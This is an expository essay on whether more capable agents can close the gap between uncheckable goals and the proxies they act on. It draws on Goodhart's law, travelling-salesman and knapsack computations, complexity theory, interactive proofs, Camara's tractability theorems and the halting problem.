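# Does growing capability close the gap between goals an agent cannot check and the proxies it acts on?

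## What does it mean to have a goal you cannot check?

In decision theory and in research on artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses its actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, a company or a chess program. The simplest textbook agents can tell how well they are doing. A chess program, for example, can detect checkmate. But many agents have goals they cannot check. A parent may want a child to have a good life, and a charity may want to help people who will be born long after its last trustee has died, and neither will ever find out how well they did in the end. Such agents act on something they can measure, like school reports or money raised, and hope that it correlates with what they care about.

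It is an open question whether smarter agents can more safely assume that their proxies match their goals, and a well-known claim about AI depends on the answer. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, with a few exceptions, an agent could have any final goal however intelligent it is. If some goals stay uncheckable at every level of intelligence, a superintelligent agent with such a goal would always act on a proxy instead, and it becomes unclear how much the thesis establishes.

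### Goals, proxies and capability

A goal is what an agent values for its own sake, whether or not it can tell when it has achieved it. Researchers often write a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a theoretical paper on agents with limited computing resources, defines a utility function U that assigns a real number to each complete history of the world. The function is external to the agent, whose program may contain a copy of it but need not. A goal defined this way can be uncheckable, because a mathematical function can assign a number to every history even if nobody can work out what those numbers are.

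A proxy is a quantity the agent can evaluate and acts on in place of its goal. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines the AI alignment problem, roughly the problem of getting a system to do what people want, as the gap between the true objective and the proxy used for learning. In one of its examples, a cow detector learns from pictures of cows in grassy fields, comes to rely on the grass, and misses a cow standing on sand. So a proxy consists of a scoring rule and the situations in which someone applies it, and either can be wrong. In the cow example the engineers have the goal and the machine has the proxy, whereas an agent with an uncheckable goal has both.

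The parent's goal is the child's good life rather than good school reports mostly because of how the parent responds when the two diverge. A parent who wants the child to have a good life stops trusting the reports after discovering that the school inflates its marks, while a parent who only wanted good reports has no reason to mind. Bostrom qualifies his thesis by noting that for an agent to "have" a set of motivations, those motivations may need to be functionally integrated with its decision-making. An uncheckable goal can plausibly pass that test by governing when the agent revises or drops its proxy, even if the agent never computes a score for the goal itself.

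A world model is the agent's internal account of how things are and what its actions would cause. It is always a simplification because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, an agent that is part of the world it acts on is smaller than that world and cannot store an accurate, detailed copy of it. An agent's capability is its computing power together with the quality of its world model and search. *General agents contain world models* (2025) offers one way to measure the resulting performance, using two numbers: how often the agent fails compared with the best possible agent, and the depth of goal (roughly, how many sub-goals it has to string together) up to which that failure rate holds. The agent may not know how close it comes to the best possible performance.

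### Three jobs inside the word "checking"

Suppose a courier wants the shortest round trip through a long list of stops. Mathematicians call this the travelling salesman problem, and the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes the largest case on real roads that anyone has solved outright.

One job is to score an outcome after it has happened. The courier comes home and adds up the time each leg took. For 81,998 stops, that means adding 81,998 numbers, which a phone can do in an instant.

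Another job is to predict, before setting out, which action leads to which outcome. The Waterloo team used routing software to estimate the walking time between every pair of bars, and the resulting table of 3,361,795,003 estimates served as the world model. According to the table, the winning route takes 178 days, 1 hour, 56 minutes and 17 seconds of walking. If a footbridge on the route closed, that prediction would be wrong, but the table would stay the same.

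The last job, knowing that nothing better was available, is by far the hardest of the three. There are roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes possible tours, so checking them one at a time is hopeless. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* gives the timetable. On 10 December 2024 the team sent the table to Keld Helsgaun, a specialist in finding good tours. An hour later he had a route of 15,399,990 seconds, and the next day he had one of 15,386,177. That was the shortest possible route, but nobody knew it yet. By 14 December three independent runs had reached the same length, which made the team confident. The proof took about two more months, and the whole project used about 44 years of computing time, summed over many processors.

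The proof sets a lower bound on the length of any tour and raises it until it equals the length of Helsgaun's route. The team first had a computer solve an easier problem, in which the traveller may use fractions of a link between two stops, as long as the fractions at every stop add up to two. Every genuine tour obeys that rule (a link counts as 1 if the tour uses it and 0 if it does not), so the best answer to the easier problem can never be longer than the shortest genuine tour. To raise this bound, the team added more rules that all genuine tours obey and split the problem into what eventually became 2,121 subproblems.

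The proven lower bound on a route's length is sometimes less than the length of the best route found. For a 71,009-stop tour of China, the University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* lists a best route of length 4,566,506 and a lower bound of 4,565,452. An agent with that route can calculate its length exactly and show that any shorter route would save at most about one part in 4,300, but it cannot tell whether a shorter route exists.

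How much this matters depends on how the goal is worded. An agent can check that it has found "a round of under 179 days" just by scoring the round, but to check that it has found "the shortest round" it needs proof that no shorter one exists. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky divides the thinking of an agent that wants paperclips into predicting how many paperclips a given policy would produce and searching for a policy that would produce a high number. A high number is enough, so an agent could be very good at making paperclips and still be unable to show that it had made as many as possible.

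### Four ways for a goal to be uncheckable

A goal is uncheckable if the agent cannot establish, with the means it has, that the goal has been achieved. This may be true only for now or at any level of capability, depending on what prevents the agent from checking.

A goal may be impossible to check because checking it takes too much calculation. An example is finding the cheapest delivery plan for many stops, known as the travelling salesman problem. Computer scientists call a problem tractable when the time to compute the answer grows polynomially with the size of the problem, for example as the square or cube of the number of stops, rather than doubling with each extra stop. Nobody has found a method that guarantees this for the travelling salesman problem. The courier still has a decent proxy, because good routes are easy to find and compare. Yudkowsky describes a goal that lacks even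 such a proxy, which is to make the SHA512 hash of a digitized quantum state of the universe equal zero as often as possible. A hash is a number computed from some data, and a slight change to the data changes the hash unpredictably, so an agent can't tell whether it is getting closer to zero.

A goal can also be uncheckable because no calculation could check it. Suppose an agent wants a certain machine never to stop. If the machine stops, the agent knows at once that it has failed. If the machine is still running after a billion years, the agent still doesn't know whether it has succeeded, because the machine might stop tomorrow. For some machines, reading the program is enough, such as when it contains a loop with no exit. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can take the description of any machine and always answer correctly whether it will stop. *Embedded Agency* cites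 this, the halting problem, as the classic example of a question that Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot answer. A quantity is computable if some program that always finishes would produce it, however long that took, so the cheapest delivery plan is computable but a general answer to whether a machine ever stops is not.

An agent that aims at the welfare of people in a million years cannot check its goal because it has to act long before the relevant data exist. The goal might be clear, and easy to compute with those data. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) treats a version of this problem as the normal condition of every agent. Ideally, an agent would compute its utility from the actual state of its environment. Since that is impossible, designers commonly compute it from the agent's observations. The paper proposes computing it from the agent's learned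 model of the environment instead, which lets the agent care about things it does not directly observe. The result is still a proxy, and it is only as good as the model.

Finally, there may be no agreed test. Someone may want to lead a good life, or to be sure that a being is conscious before giving it a say in anything. Even with unlimited computing power and a complete physical description of the life or the being, this person would have no accepted rule for getting from the description to a verdict. Philosophers disagree about what sort of difficulty this is. If there is a fact about which beings are conscious, it seems to be out of sight, and nobody has an instrument to detect it. If there is no such fact, people will have to decide which beings to count as conscious, and no instrument would help.

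Engineers face a milder version of this problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua observe that nobody knows how to write a complete formula for "drive safely and comfortably", so developers may train a car to imitate human drivers. One system can then score better on average than another by predicting ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better, even if it handles a rare hazard far worse. They contrast this with proving a precisely stated theorem, where a sound proof checker leaves no gap between the test and the goal.

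Real goals are often hard to check for more than one reason. A charity that wants distant generations to have good lives cannot observe those lives or say exactly what would make them good.

### What "the proxy converges to the goal" could mean

Let U(x) be the true value of an outcome x, and P(x) the score that the proxy gives it at some level of capability. The claim that the proxy converges to the goal as capability grows could mean three things. The first is that the scores converge, so that P(x) approaches U(x). The second is that the choices converge, so that the true value of the option P ranks highest approaches that of the best option available. The third is that knowledge converges, so that the agent can tell that its scores or choices have converged, or at least how far off they still are.

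An agent can make the best choice even when its scores are wrong. Suppose the table of walking times overstates every leg by ten per cent. Each route's score is then wrong, and stays wrong, but the shortest route according to the table is still the shortest route.

Going the other way, from good scores to good choices, takes some care. Suppose P is never off by more than ε for any outcome. Let x̂ be the outcome the agent picks because P ranks it highest, and x* the outcome that is truly best. Then

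U(x̂) ≥ P(x̂) − ε ≥ P(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε,

so the agent loses at most 2ε by trusting the proxy. The argument needs the error to be small for every outcome at once. Where the options are infinitely many, the scores might instead settle one outcome at a time. At each level of capability there could then still be some outcome that the proxy wildly overrates, and an agent that hunts for high scores is liable to pick exactly that one. This is one way to arrive at Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once someone optimizes it.

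An agent can have the right answer before anyone knows it is right, as in the Korean case, where Helsgaun had the right route months before anyone could prove it. An agent can also be right without ever being able to know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes an ornithologist who examines ravens one at a time to find out whether all ravens are black. She says yes after the first black raven and changes her answer if she sees one of another colour. Whatever colours the ravens are, she eventually settles on the right answer about the ones she will observe. But if they are all black, she never becomes certain, because the next one might be white. A more cautious colleague, who refuses to go beyond the evidence, would never give the right answer in that case because she would still be waiting for certainty.

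### Does capability close the gap?

On the optimistic view, most uncheckable goals are only uncheckable so far. Methods for finding the shortest route through many stops, for example, keep improving. The University of Waterloo quotes a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the most efficient route between 22 cities, but that assumes the laptop has to try every route. A tour of 49,687 British pubs, solved in 2018, took 18 months and about 250 years of processor time. The Korean tour, with far more stops, took three months and about 44 years of processor time, although the Waterloo team wonders whether it got lucky with that map. Better world models should likewise let an agent infer much that it cannot see. Even the lack of a test may be less of a barrier than it seems. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single formula nobody can write with a large collection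 of specific requirements, then testing a system on requirements it has not encountered before. They concede that choosing requirements that faithfully capture what people want remains an open problem.

The pessimistic view accepts that growing capability can sometimes close the gap but denies that this is typical. Turing's proof applies to computers of any speed. An agent inside the world stays smaller than the world however much it learns, and if there is no fact about what makes a life good, more intelligence will not find one. Capability may also widen the gap, because a stronger search finds flaws in a proxy that a weaker one would have missed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes it brings about catastrophe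 and would have done better to ignore the proxy and act uninformed. In the same model, under a mild condition, some proxy with only modest information about the goal leads to better results than today's, provided the agent's capability stays low enough.

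## Which goals come within reach as computing power grows?

If an agent can't check a goal only because the calculation takes too long, a fast enough agent should be able to do without a proxy. The speed required depends on how steeply the amount of computation rises with the size of the problem.

### What a thousandfold speed-up buys

Multiplying two square tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, where n is the number of rows. With a thousand times more computing power, an agent can multiply tables with ten times as many rows in the same time, because (10n)³ = 1,000n³.

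Suppose a hiker has n items, each with a value and a weight, and wants the most valuable selection that stays under a weight limit. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem. Each item is either in or out, so there are 2ⁿ possible selections, and each extra item doubles the work of trying them all. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a thousandfold increase in computing power lets the hiker consider about ten more items.

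| Steps available | Largest n at a cost of n³ | Largest n at a cost of 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 1,000 | 29 |
| 10¹² | 10,000 | 39 |
| 10¹⁵ | 100,000 | 49 |
| 10¹²⁰ | 10⁴⁰ | 398 |

The number in the bottom row comes from *Computational capacity of the universe*, in which the physicist Lloyd estimated that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since it began. He started from Margolus and Levitin's theorem in quantum mechanics that a system with energy E can take at most 2E/(πħ) steps per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. He then estimated the energy of all the matter in the region from which information could have reached us, calculated how many steps per second that energy allows, and multiplied by the age of the universe. The result simplifies to (t/t_P)², where t is the universe's age and t_P is the Planck time, about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴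 seconds.

So if the whole universe had done nothing but try selections for the hiker, at one operation each, it would by now have tried every selection from just under 400 items. Lloyd also estimated, deliberately high, that all human-built computers had performed about 2 × 10³¹ operations by 2001, which is enough for 103 items. Using the entire universe instead of those computers adds fewer than 300 items. By Lloyd's formula, waiting until the universe is twice as old would quadruple the number of operations, which adds two more items.

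The real ceiling is lower than these figures, which hold only if all matter computes at the quantum speed limit and none is used for cooling or correcting errors. They also hold only if the agent tries selections one at a time. Grover's algorithm, a search method for quantum computers, needs only about 2ⁿᐟ² steps, which would raise the ceiling to around 800 items. More importantly, an agent doesn't have to use brute force. The Waterloo team proved that its Korean tour was the shortest of far more possible tours than the universe could have listed. The ceiling therefore matters only for goals where no method does much better than brute force, which complexity theorists try to identify.

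### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some program can always answer in at most knᶜ steps, where n is the length of the input and k and c are fixed numbers. One example is whether a road map contains a route between two towns.

The class NP contains questions for which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) gives a knapsack problem with ten items and a weight limit of 265. The second, fifth and eighth items reach a value of 375 within that limit, which anyone can confirm by adding up three values and three weights. But no one knows a kind of evidence that is always short for claims such as "no selection is worth more than 375". The goals "a round of under 179 days"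 and "the shortest round" differ in the same way.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield polynomial-time methods for everything in NP. Finding the best knapsack and finding the shortest tour are both NP-hard. Most theorists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved it. This conjecture is known as P ≠ NP. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) cites a 2018 poll in which 88 per cent of theoretical computer scientists agreed with it. Proofs that a goal is intractable usually rest on this conjecture or a stronger one.

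PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the player whose turn it is can force a win in the board game Hex, where two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. A computer can follow one line of play to the end, note who won, erase its working and try the next line, so it needs little memory but a lot of time. A winning plan has to cover every possible reply, so there is no obvious short proof that one exists. Every problem in P is in NP, and every problem in NP is in PSPACE, but nobody has even proved that PSPACE is larger than P.

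These classes describe how the computation a problem requires grows with the problem's size, so they apply equally to slow and fast agents. As Camara points out, an intractable problem is intractable for both a child and an expert with a supercomputer. The expert can only solve somewhat larger instances. The standard for tractability is also loose, since a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as tractable even though it is useless in practice.

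### How close can a cheap method come?

An agent that can't find the best outcome may still get close to it. In the ten-item example, the hiker can use a quick method that computer scientists call greedy, which packs items in order of value per unit of weight, highest first. This puts in five items worth 322 in total and leaves room for 42 more units of weight. The lightest remaining item weighs 43, so the hiker has to stop, with 86 per cent of the best possible value.

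The hiker can also use the Waterloo team's method of allowing fractions to show, with little computation, that 322 is not far below the best value. If items could be cut up, the hiker would fill the last 42 units with a piece of the next item in the order, bringing the total to 380.8. Whole items can't beat that total, so 322 is at least 84 per cent of the best value.

With more computing, the hiker can guarantee a total closer to the best possible. Suppose the hiker will accept a loss of a fraction ε of the best total. The hiker leaves out any item too heavy to carry by itself and rounds every other value down to a multiple of εv/n, where v is the highest remaining value and n is the number of items. Each item loses less than εv/n, so a whole selection loses less than εv. The best selection is worth at least v, because the most valuable remaining item fits by itself, so the loss is less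 than a fraction ε of the best total. After the rounding, a selection's total can take only about n²/ε different values. The hiker goes through the items one at a time and keeps a table of the lightest way to reach each total, which takes about n³/ε steps. For a goal like this, capability therefore closes the gap at a known rate. Halving the guaranteed error doubles the work, so a thousandfold increase in computing cuts the error from 10 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

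Other goals are hard to approximate beyond a certain point. Suppose a committee has to settle a long list of yes-or-no questions. Each member names a preferred answer to three of them and is satisfied if at least one goes her way. The committee wants to satisfy as many members as possible, which is the Max-3SAT problem. If it tosses a coin for each question, each member has a 1/8 chance of losing all three, so 7/8 of the members are satisfied on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, even when some set of answers would satisfy everyone. So if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a fixed fraction higher than the coin-toss average.

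Suppose an agent wants to find the largest group of people in a social network who all know one another, which is called the maximum clique problem. If the network has n people, picking any one person gives a "group" at least 1/n as large as the largest. Building on Håstad's work, David Zuckerman showed in 2006 that it is NP-hard to guarantee even 1/n⁰·⁹⁹ of the largest size, and the same is true for any exponent between 0 and 1. Unless P = NP, a fast method can therefore guarantee little more than picking one person does.

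### What the worst case leaves out

All of these hardness results are about guarantees that cover every possible input, so they don't measure how often an agent will meet a hard one. For problems including knapsack and the travelling salesman, Bossaerts and colleagues report that the hardest cases tend to lie within a narrow range of certain parameters. An agent might rarely meet such cases, but Bossaerts and colleagues add that many of the real-world cases researchers have examined were hard.

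Problems of about the same size can also differ greatly in difficulty. In one experiment, people had five minutes to solve knapsack problems with 10 to 12 items. The researchers graded each problem by how many items someone would have to choose correctly before the greedy method could complete the solution. About 77 per cent of participants solved the problems where that number was zero, and about 7 per cent solved those where it was four. Participants did worse on the harder problems despite spending more effort on them.

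There is also a limit to what complexity theory can establish about any one agent. Camara observes that no single decision is intractable, because a program could have the right answer stored in it. An agent with one goal in one world might face only a single enormous decision, and some very short program prints the best plan. Identifying that program means solving the original problem, but the theory doesn't rule out that the agent gets lucky. The Waterloo team wondered whether it had been lucky with its map.

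### Checking an answer you could not have found

An agent may be able to check a claim that it could never have worked out itself. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) includes interactive proofs among the "spectacular discoveries" of complexity theory since the 1970s. In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a much stronger, untrusted solver and uses random choices to catch false answers.

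Suppose a friend tells a colour-blind man that two balls, which look identical to him, have different colours. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but if they don't, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers in a row therefore convince him that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference.

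The same idea works for claims about huge calculations. Take the claim that no way of setting n yes-or-no variables satisfies a certain formula. The checker turns the formula into a polynomial g that equals 1 for each setting that satisfies the formula and 0 for each setting that doesn't. The claim is then that g adds up to 0 over all 2ⁿ settings, which is far too many for the checker to add up. The proof goes like this, with all arithmetic done modulo a prime larger than 2ⁿ:

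1. The solver sends a polynomial g₁ in one variable. It is supposed to be the sum of g over all the other variables, with the first variable left open.
2. The checker confirms that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 0, picks a random number r, and asks the solver to prove that g₁(r) is the correct sum when the first variable equals r.
3. They repeat this for each remaining variable. At the end there is nothing left to add up, and the checker computes a single value of g and compares it with the solver's last claim.

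If the original claim is false, the solver can pass the first test only by sending a wrong polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so the wrong one almost certainly gives a wrong value at r. The solver must then defend another false claim, and this repeats until the checker does its own calculation and finds the error.

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan developed this method, and in 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to every problem in PSPACE. Conversely, every problem whose answers can be checked this way is in PSPACE. The combined result is written IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for "interactive proof". In principle, a modest computer could check that a Hex position is winning, or that a tour is the shortest, with almost no chance of error, by questioning a powerful machine whose answers may be false.

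What an agent can check therefore depends partly on which solvers it can question. But answering may take a solver an astronomical amount of work, so there might be no solver able to answer questions about very large problems. The most capable agent in existence also has no stronger solver to ask.

### Which utility functions can an agent maximize?

Economists often assume that a rational agent maximizes its expected utility. In Leonard Savage's standard account, an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if it assigned a probability to each possible state of the world and a utility to each consequence, then picked the act with the highest average utility. One of the axioms requires the agent to rank every available act. Ten goods already make 1,024 bundles to rank, and Bossaerts and colleagues note that a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 items.

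Bossaerts and colleagues argue that maximizing utility in Savage's sense is intractable in most situations, because many economic decisions resemble the knapsack problem or contain it. Defenders of Savage usually reply that people only have to behave as if they had done the calculation. Bossaerts and colleagues answer that behaving this way would itself solve the intractable problem, whatever went on in the person's head.

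More data doesn't help much either, because the hiker already knows every value and weight. Bossaerts and colleagues simulated a decision-maker who tries random selections and updates her beliefs about which items belong in the best one. After 30 tries, her beliefs were still fluctuating. There are only 82 ways to fill that knapsack, so she would have done better to list them all.

Camara specifies more exactly which utility functions are too hard to maximize. His agent makes n decisions at once, picking one gamble from a short list for each. It can combine its picks freely, without a budget. If every list has k gambles, there are kⁿ combinations. His tractability axiom requires that some program can make the agent's choice from any such menu of lists in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description. He calls the agent's choices rational if they always maximize the expected value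 of some continuous utility function u, whether or not u is what the agent cares about.

His first theorem concerns agents that treat all their decisions alike, such as an investor who doesn't care which asset a dollar comes from. If P ≠ NP, the choices of such an agent can be both rational and tractable only if u is additively separable, which means that

u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ).

An agent with a utility function like this can make every decision in isolation, but ordinary goals don't have this form. An investor who cares only about total income, for example, has such a function only if she is indifferent to risk, because a function of the total splits up in this way only if it is linear. *High-Dimensional Decision Theory* (Camara 2020) describes a risk-averse insurance company that has to accept or reject each of n contracts. Two contracts that both lose money in a bad wildfire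 season are more dangerous together than apart, so the company can't judge them separately, and finding the best set of contracts is NP-hard.

Links between decisions cause so much trouble because choices that look equally good separately can differ in combination. Suppose an agent cares only about its largest prize, so that u(x) is the maximum of the xᵢ. Camara's example is someone who can eat only one fruit before the rest spoil. For each of two fruits, she must choose whether to receive it on heads or on tails of the same coin flip. If she picks heads for one and tails for the other, she is sure to eat. If she considers each fruit separately, heads and tails look equally good, so she may pick heads for both and go hungry half the time.

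Choosing bets across many decisions to maximize the expected value of the largest prize is NP-hard. Each decision can represent a yes-or-no variable, with one gamble for "yes" and one for "no". Each requirement in a list, such as "variable 1 is yes or variable 2 is no", gets an equal share of the probability. Within that share, a gamble pays 1 if it meets the requirement and 0 otherwise. The expected value of the largest prize is then the fraction of requirements that the agent's picks meet. An agent that could always maximize this value quickly could also quickly find the setting of the variables that meets the most requirements, which is a known NP-hard problem. Camara proves that a similar construction works for every symmetric utility function that is not additively separable.

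Agents that treat some decisions differently from others can pursue a slightly wider range of goals. Suppose someone is choosing where to live and how much gasoline and how many snow boots and swimsuits to buy. Each product's value to her depends on where she lives but not on the other products. She can work out the best purchases for each possible home and then compare homes.

To find out how many such links an agent can handle, Camara draws a graph with a dot for each decision. He joins two dots with a line if the utility function can't be split into a part that leaves out the first decision and a part that leaves out the second. The graph's Hadwiger number is the size of the largest set of dots, all joined to one another, that he can produce by deleting dots and merging neighbouring ones. In the example about where to live, it is 2, however many products there are. If every decision is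 linked to every other, it is n, the number of decisions. Camara calls a utility function Hadwiger separable if its Hadwiger number grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

His second theorem is that choices can be both rational and tractable only if the utility function is Hadwiger separable. The theorem depends on a conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP, which is roughly that no program can solve the satisfiability problem much faster than exponential time, even with some precomputed help. His third theorem is a partial converse. If a utility function is Hadwiger separable and easy to compute for any outcome, then a step-by-step method like the house-hunter's can maximize it in polynomial time, again with some precomputed help.

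### Doing well without maximizing anything

If an agent's real goal fails Camara's test, it could adopt a separable proxy and maximize that instead. His fourth theorem shows how badly this can turn out. For many goals, including the square root of total income, no rule that is both rational and tractable can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best expected value as the number of decisions grows. Yet a simple tractable rule that is not rational guarantees at least half. (The theorem assumes a conjecture of intermediate strength, that satisfiability has no polynomial-time solution even with precomputed help.)

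An example based on his proof shows how this happens. An investor faces 100 decisions and 102 equally likely futures. For each decision, she chooses between a private bet, which pays 1 in a single future in which no other private bet pays, and a shared bet, which pays 1 in each of the last two futures. She wants to maximize the expected square root of her total winnings.

An additively separable proxy that ranks more money above less scores each decision separately. The shared bet wins twice as often as the alternative, so an investor who follows the proxy picks it all 100 times. She then wins 100 in two of the 102 futures and nothing in the rest, so the expected square root of her winnings is 2 × 10/102, or about 0.20.

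Camara's greedy rule makes the decisions in order. It uses the real goal and takes earlier picks into account, but assumes all later decisions will pay nothing. It picks the shared bet first. A second shared bet would add only √2 − 1 to the square root in each of two futures, about 0.83 in total, while a private bet adds 1 in one future, so the rule picks private bets from then on. The investor gets a payoff of 1 in 101 of the 102 futures, and her expected square root is about 0.99. With 10,000 decisions, the greedy rule would do about fifty times as well as the proxy.

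Camara calls the general result a trilemma. For many goals, an agent's choices can be any two of rational, tractable and approximately optimal, but not all three.

The proxy an agent acts on can be a procedure rather than a simpler score for each outcome. For many intractable goals, the agents that do well within their limits don't maximize any such score. The greedy investor can calculate the square root of any total, but she can't search all the combinations, so she follows a procedure instead. Someone who watched her choices would not find a utility function that she was maximizing.

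The greedy rule breaks only the axiom of continuity, and Camara notes that one could still describe it as maximizing a series of scores in strict order of priority. Other good rules depart further from the axioms. One compares a rational rule's selection with the greedy rule's and keeps whichever serves the real goal better, so it never does worse than the rational rule and also guarantees at least half of the best value. No fixed ranking of outcomes explains its choices, because which rule it follows depends on the menu. Another method uses random choices and, when the goal is the largest prize, guarantees about 63 per cent of the best value.

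An obvious objection is that this argument relies on worst cases. *Tractable Choice*, Camara's short 2023 account of his results, describes a program that solves 99 per cent of problems in a minute and takes a year over the rest. A sensible agent would run it for a minute and, if there was still no answer, settle for something worse. It is not clear why that agent's problem should be called intractable.

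Camara replies that the agent's behaviour is tractable, since it always takes about a minute, but not rational in the economists' sense, which requires every choice to be optimal. He thinks people who dislike worst-case analysis should ask for a more flexible definition of rationality, not of tractability.

This reply defends the theorems but concedes most of the objection. An agent that finds the best option 99 per cent of the time has come close to its goal by most people's standards. How close depends on how much is at stake in the other 1 per cent, which Camara's theorems don't specify.

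## Can an agent close in on a goal that no computer can evaluate?

An agent with unlimited time and memory could list every way to pack a knapsack and every delivery route, even though the number of options grows exponentially. But it still could not always work out whether a given computer program will ever stop. If its goal depends on questions like that, no computer can evaluate the goal, and the agent can at best get closer to the answer by thinking longer.

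### The halting problem

Turing's proof that no program can always tell whether another will stop goes like this in modern terms. Suppose someone had a program H that takes the text of any program and an input, always finishes, and correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever". She could then write a program D:

1. D takes the text of some program p.
2. D uses H to find out what p would do if it received its own text as input.
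3. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.

Now she gives D its own text. If H outputs "stops", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist.

The proof rules out a method that is right about every program. As with Camara's point about single decisions, it doesn't show that any particular program is unknowable. An agent whose goal concerns one machine could still guess correctly or find an argument that works for that machine.

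### What evidence could settle a goal

An imaginary log runs forever and records each day whether anyone pressed a certain button. Three similar-sounding goals differ in what a reader could ever learn from this log.

| Goal | Can a finite log confirm it? | Can a finite log refute it? | Logical form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone presses the button at least once | Yes | No | there is a day t with a press |
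| Nobody ever presses the button | No | Yes | every day t has no press |
| People press the button infinitely often | No | No | for every day m there is a later day t with a press |

"This machine never stops" has the same form as the middle row, with steps in place of days. The last row is the hardest because the presses might stop forever after a million, or start again after a million days without one. People have goals of each kind. A linguist may hope that someone will one day decipher a lost script, a conservationist may want a species never to die out, and a monk may want his temple's bell never to fall silent for good.

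*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a standard classification of such statements, the arithmetical hierarchy. It ranks a statement by how many alternating phrases, "there is" and "for every", come before a condition that a program can check. The first two goals need one such phrase and the third needs two. Each additional alternation allows statements that are harder to decide in general, and there is no highest level.

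An agent that can read the program controlling the button may do better than one that only watches the log. If the program is a loop that presses the button every morning and has no exit, the agent can prove that the presses will never end, provided the machine doesn't break. Turing's theorem is about arbitrary machines, but an agent that builds its own can choose one simple enough to reason about. So the monk can make his goal more checkable by installing a simpler bell. The conservationist did not design the ecosystem and cannot replace it with a simpler one.

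### Being right without knowing it

In 1965 Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently studied what programs can achieve if they are allowed to change their answers. The following procedure works for the halting problem:

1. Start with the answer "it never stops".
2. Run the machine one step at a time, keeping that answer.
3. If the machine stops, change the answer to "it stops" and keep that one for good.

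The answer changes at most once and always ends up right. But no program can recognize in every case when the answer has become final. A program that could would solve the halting problem, because it could wait until the answer was final and then output it.

A quantity f(x) is limit-computable if some program φ(x, k), which finishes for every x and k, gives outputs that approach f(x) as k grows. Leike and Hutter describe φ as an anytime algorithm, meaning that one can interrupt it at any time and read off a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to correct if the program has run for long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) contrasts this with quantities that a program can approximate to a precision chosen in advance, such as π. Someone who wants a hundred correct digits of π can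 compute them and then stop. An agent with a limit-computable goal can therefore have a proxy whose scores converge to the goal, but it may never know how large the remaining error is.

"Infinitely often" is out of reach even for this method. Suppose a program reads the log and guesses each day whether there will be infinitely many presses or only finitely many. An opponent who controls the button can run the same program and do the opposite:

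- On days when the guess is "finitely many", he presses the button.
- On days when the guess is "infinitely many", he leaves it alone.

If the guesses settle on "finitely many", the opponent presses the button every day from then on, so the guesses are wrong. If they settle on "infinitely many", he never presses it again, so they are wrong too. Otherwise, they never settle. The opponent can be a program, and there is a standard way to write programs that use their own text, so reading his code would not help the guesser.

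The guesser can still be right infinitely often if it answers "infinitely many" on days with a press and "finitely many" on all other days. If the presses ever end, it is right every day after the last one. If they don't, it is right on every day with a press but wrong on any day without one, and there may be infinitely many of those.

### How far capability reaches into the halting problem

The Busy Beaver numbers give a way to measure progress on the halting problem. In 1962 Tibor Radó asked how long a Turing machine with n states can run if it eventually stops. The machine starts on an endless blank tape and uses only two symbols, and its states are roughly the lines of its program. BB(n) is the longest run of any n-state machine that stops.

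Anyone who knows BB(5) can solve the halting problem for the roughly 17 trillion five-state machines by running each one for BB(5) steps. Any machine still running after that will never halt. An upper bound on BB(5) would also work. So no program can compute BB(n) for every n, and BB(n) eventually exceeds every function a program can compute.

BB(1) to BB(4) are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Allen Brady proved the last of these in 1983. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that no five-state machine that stops runs for longer, and a computer has checked the proof line by line. The right answer had therefore been available for 35 years before anyone knew it was right, compared with about two months for Helsgaun's tour of the Korean bars.

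BB(6), the value for six-state machines, may be too hard to determine. In June 2025 a contributor known as mxdys proved that it is larger than a tower of ten million 10s, each the exponent of the one below, and soon afterwards raised the bound again. Nobody could run a machine for that many steps, so proofs like this one find a pattern in the machine's behavior and use it to skip ahead.

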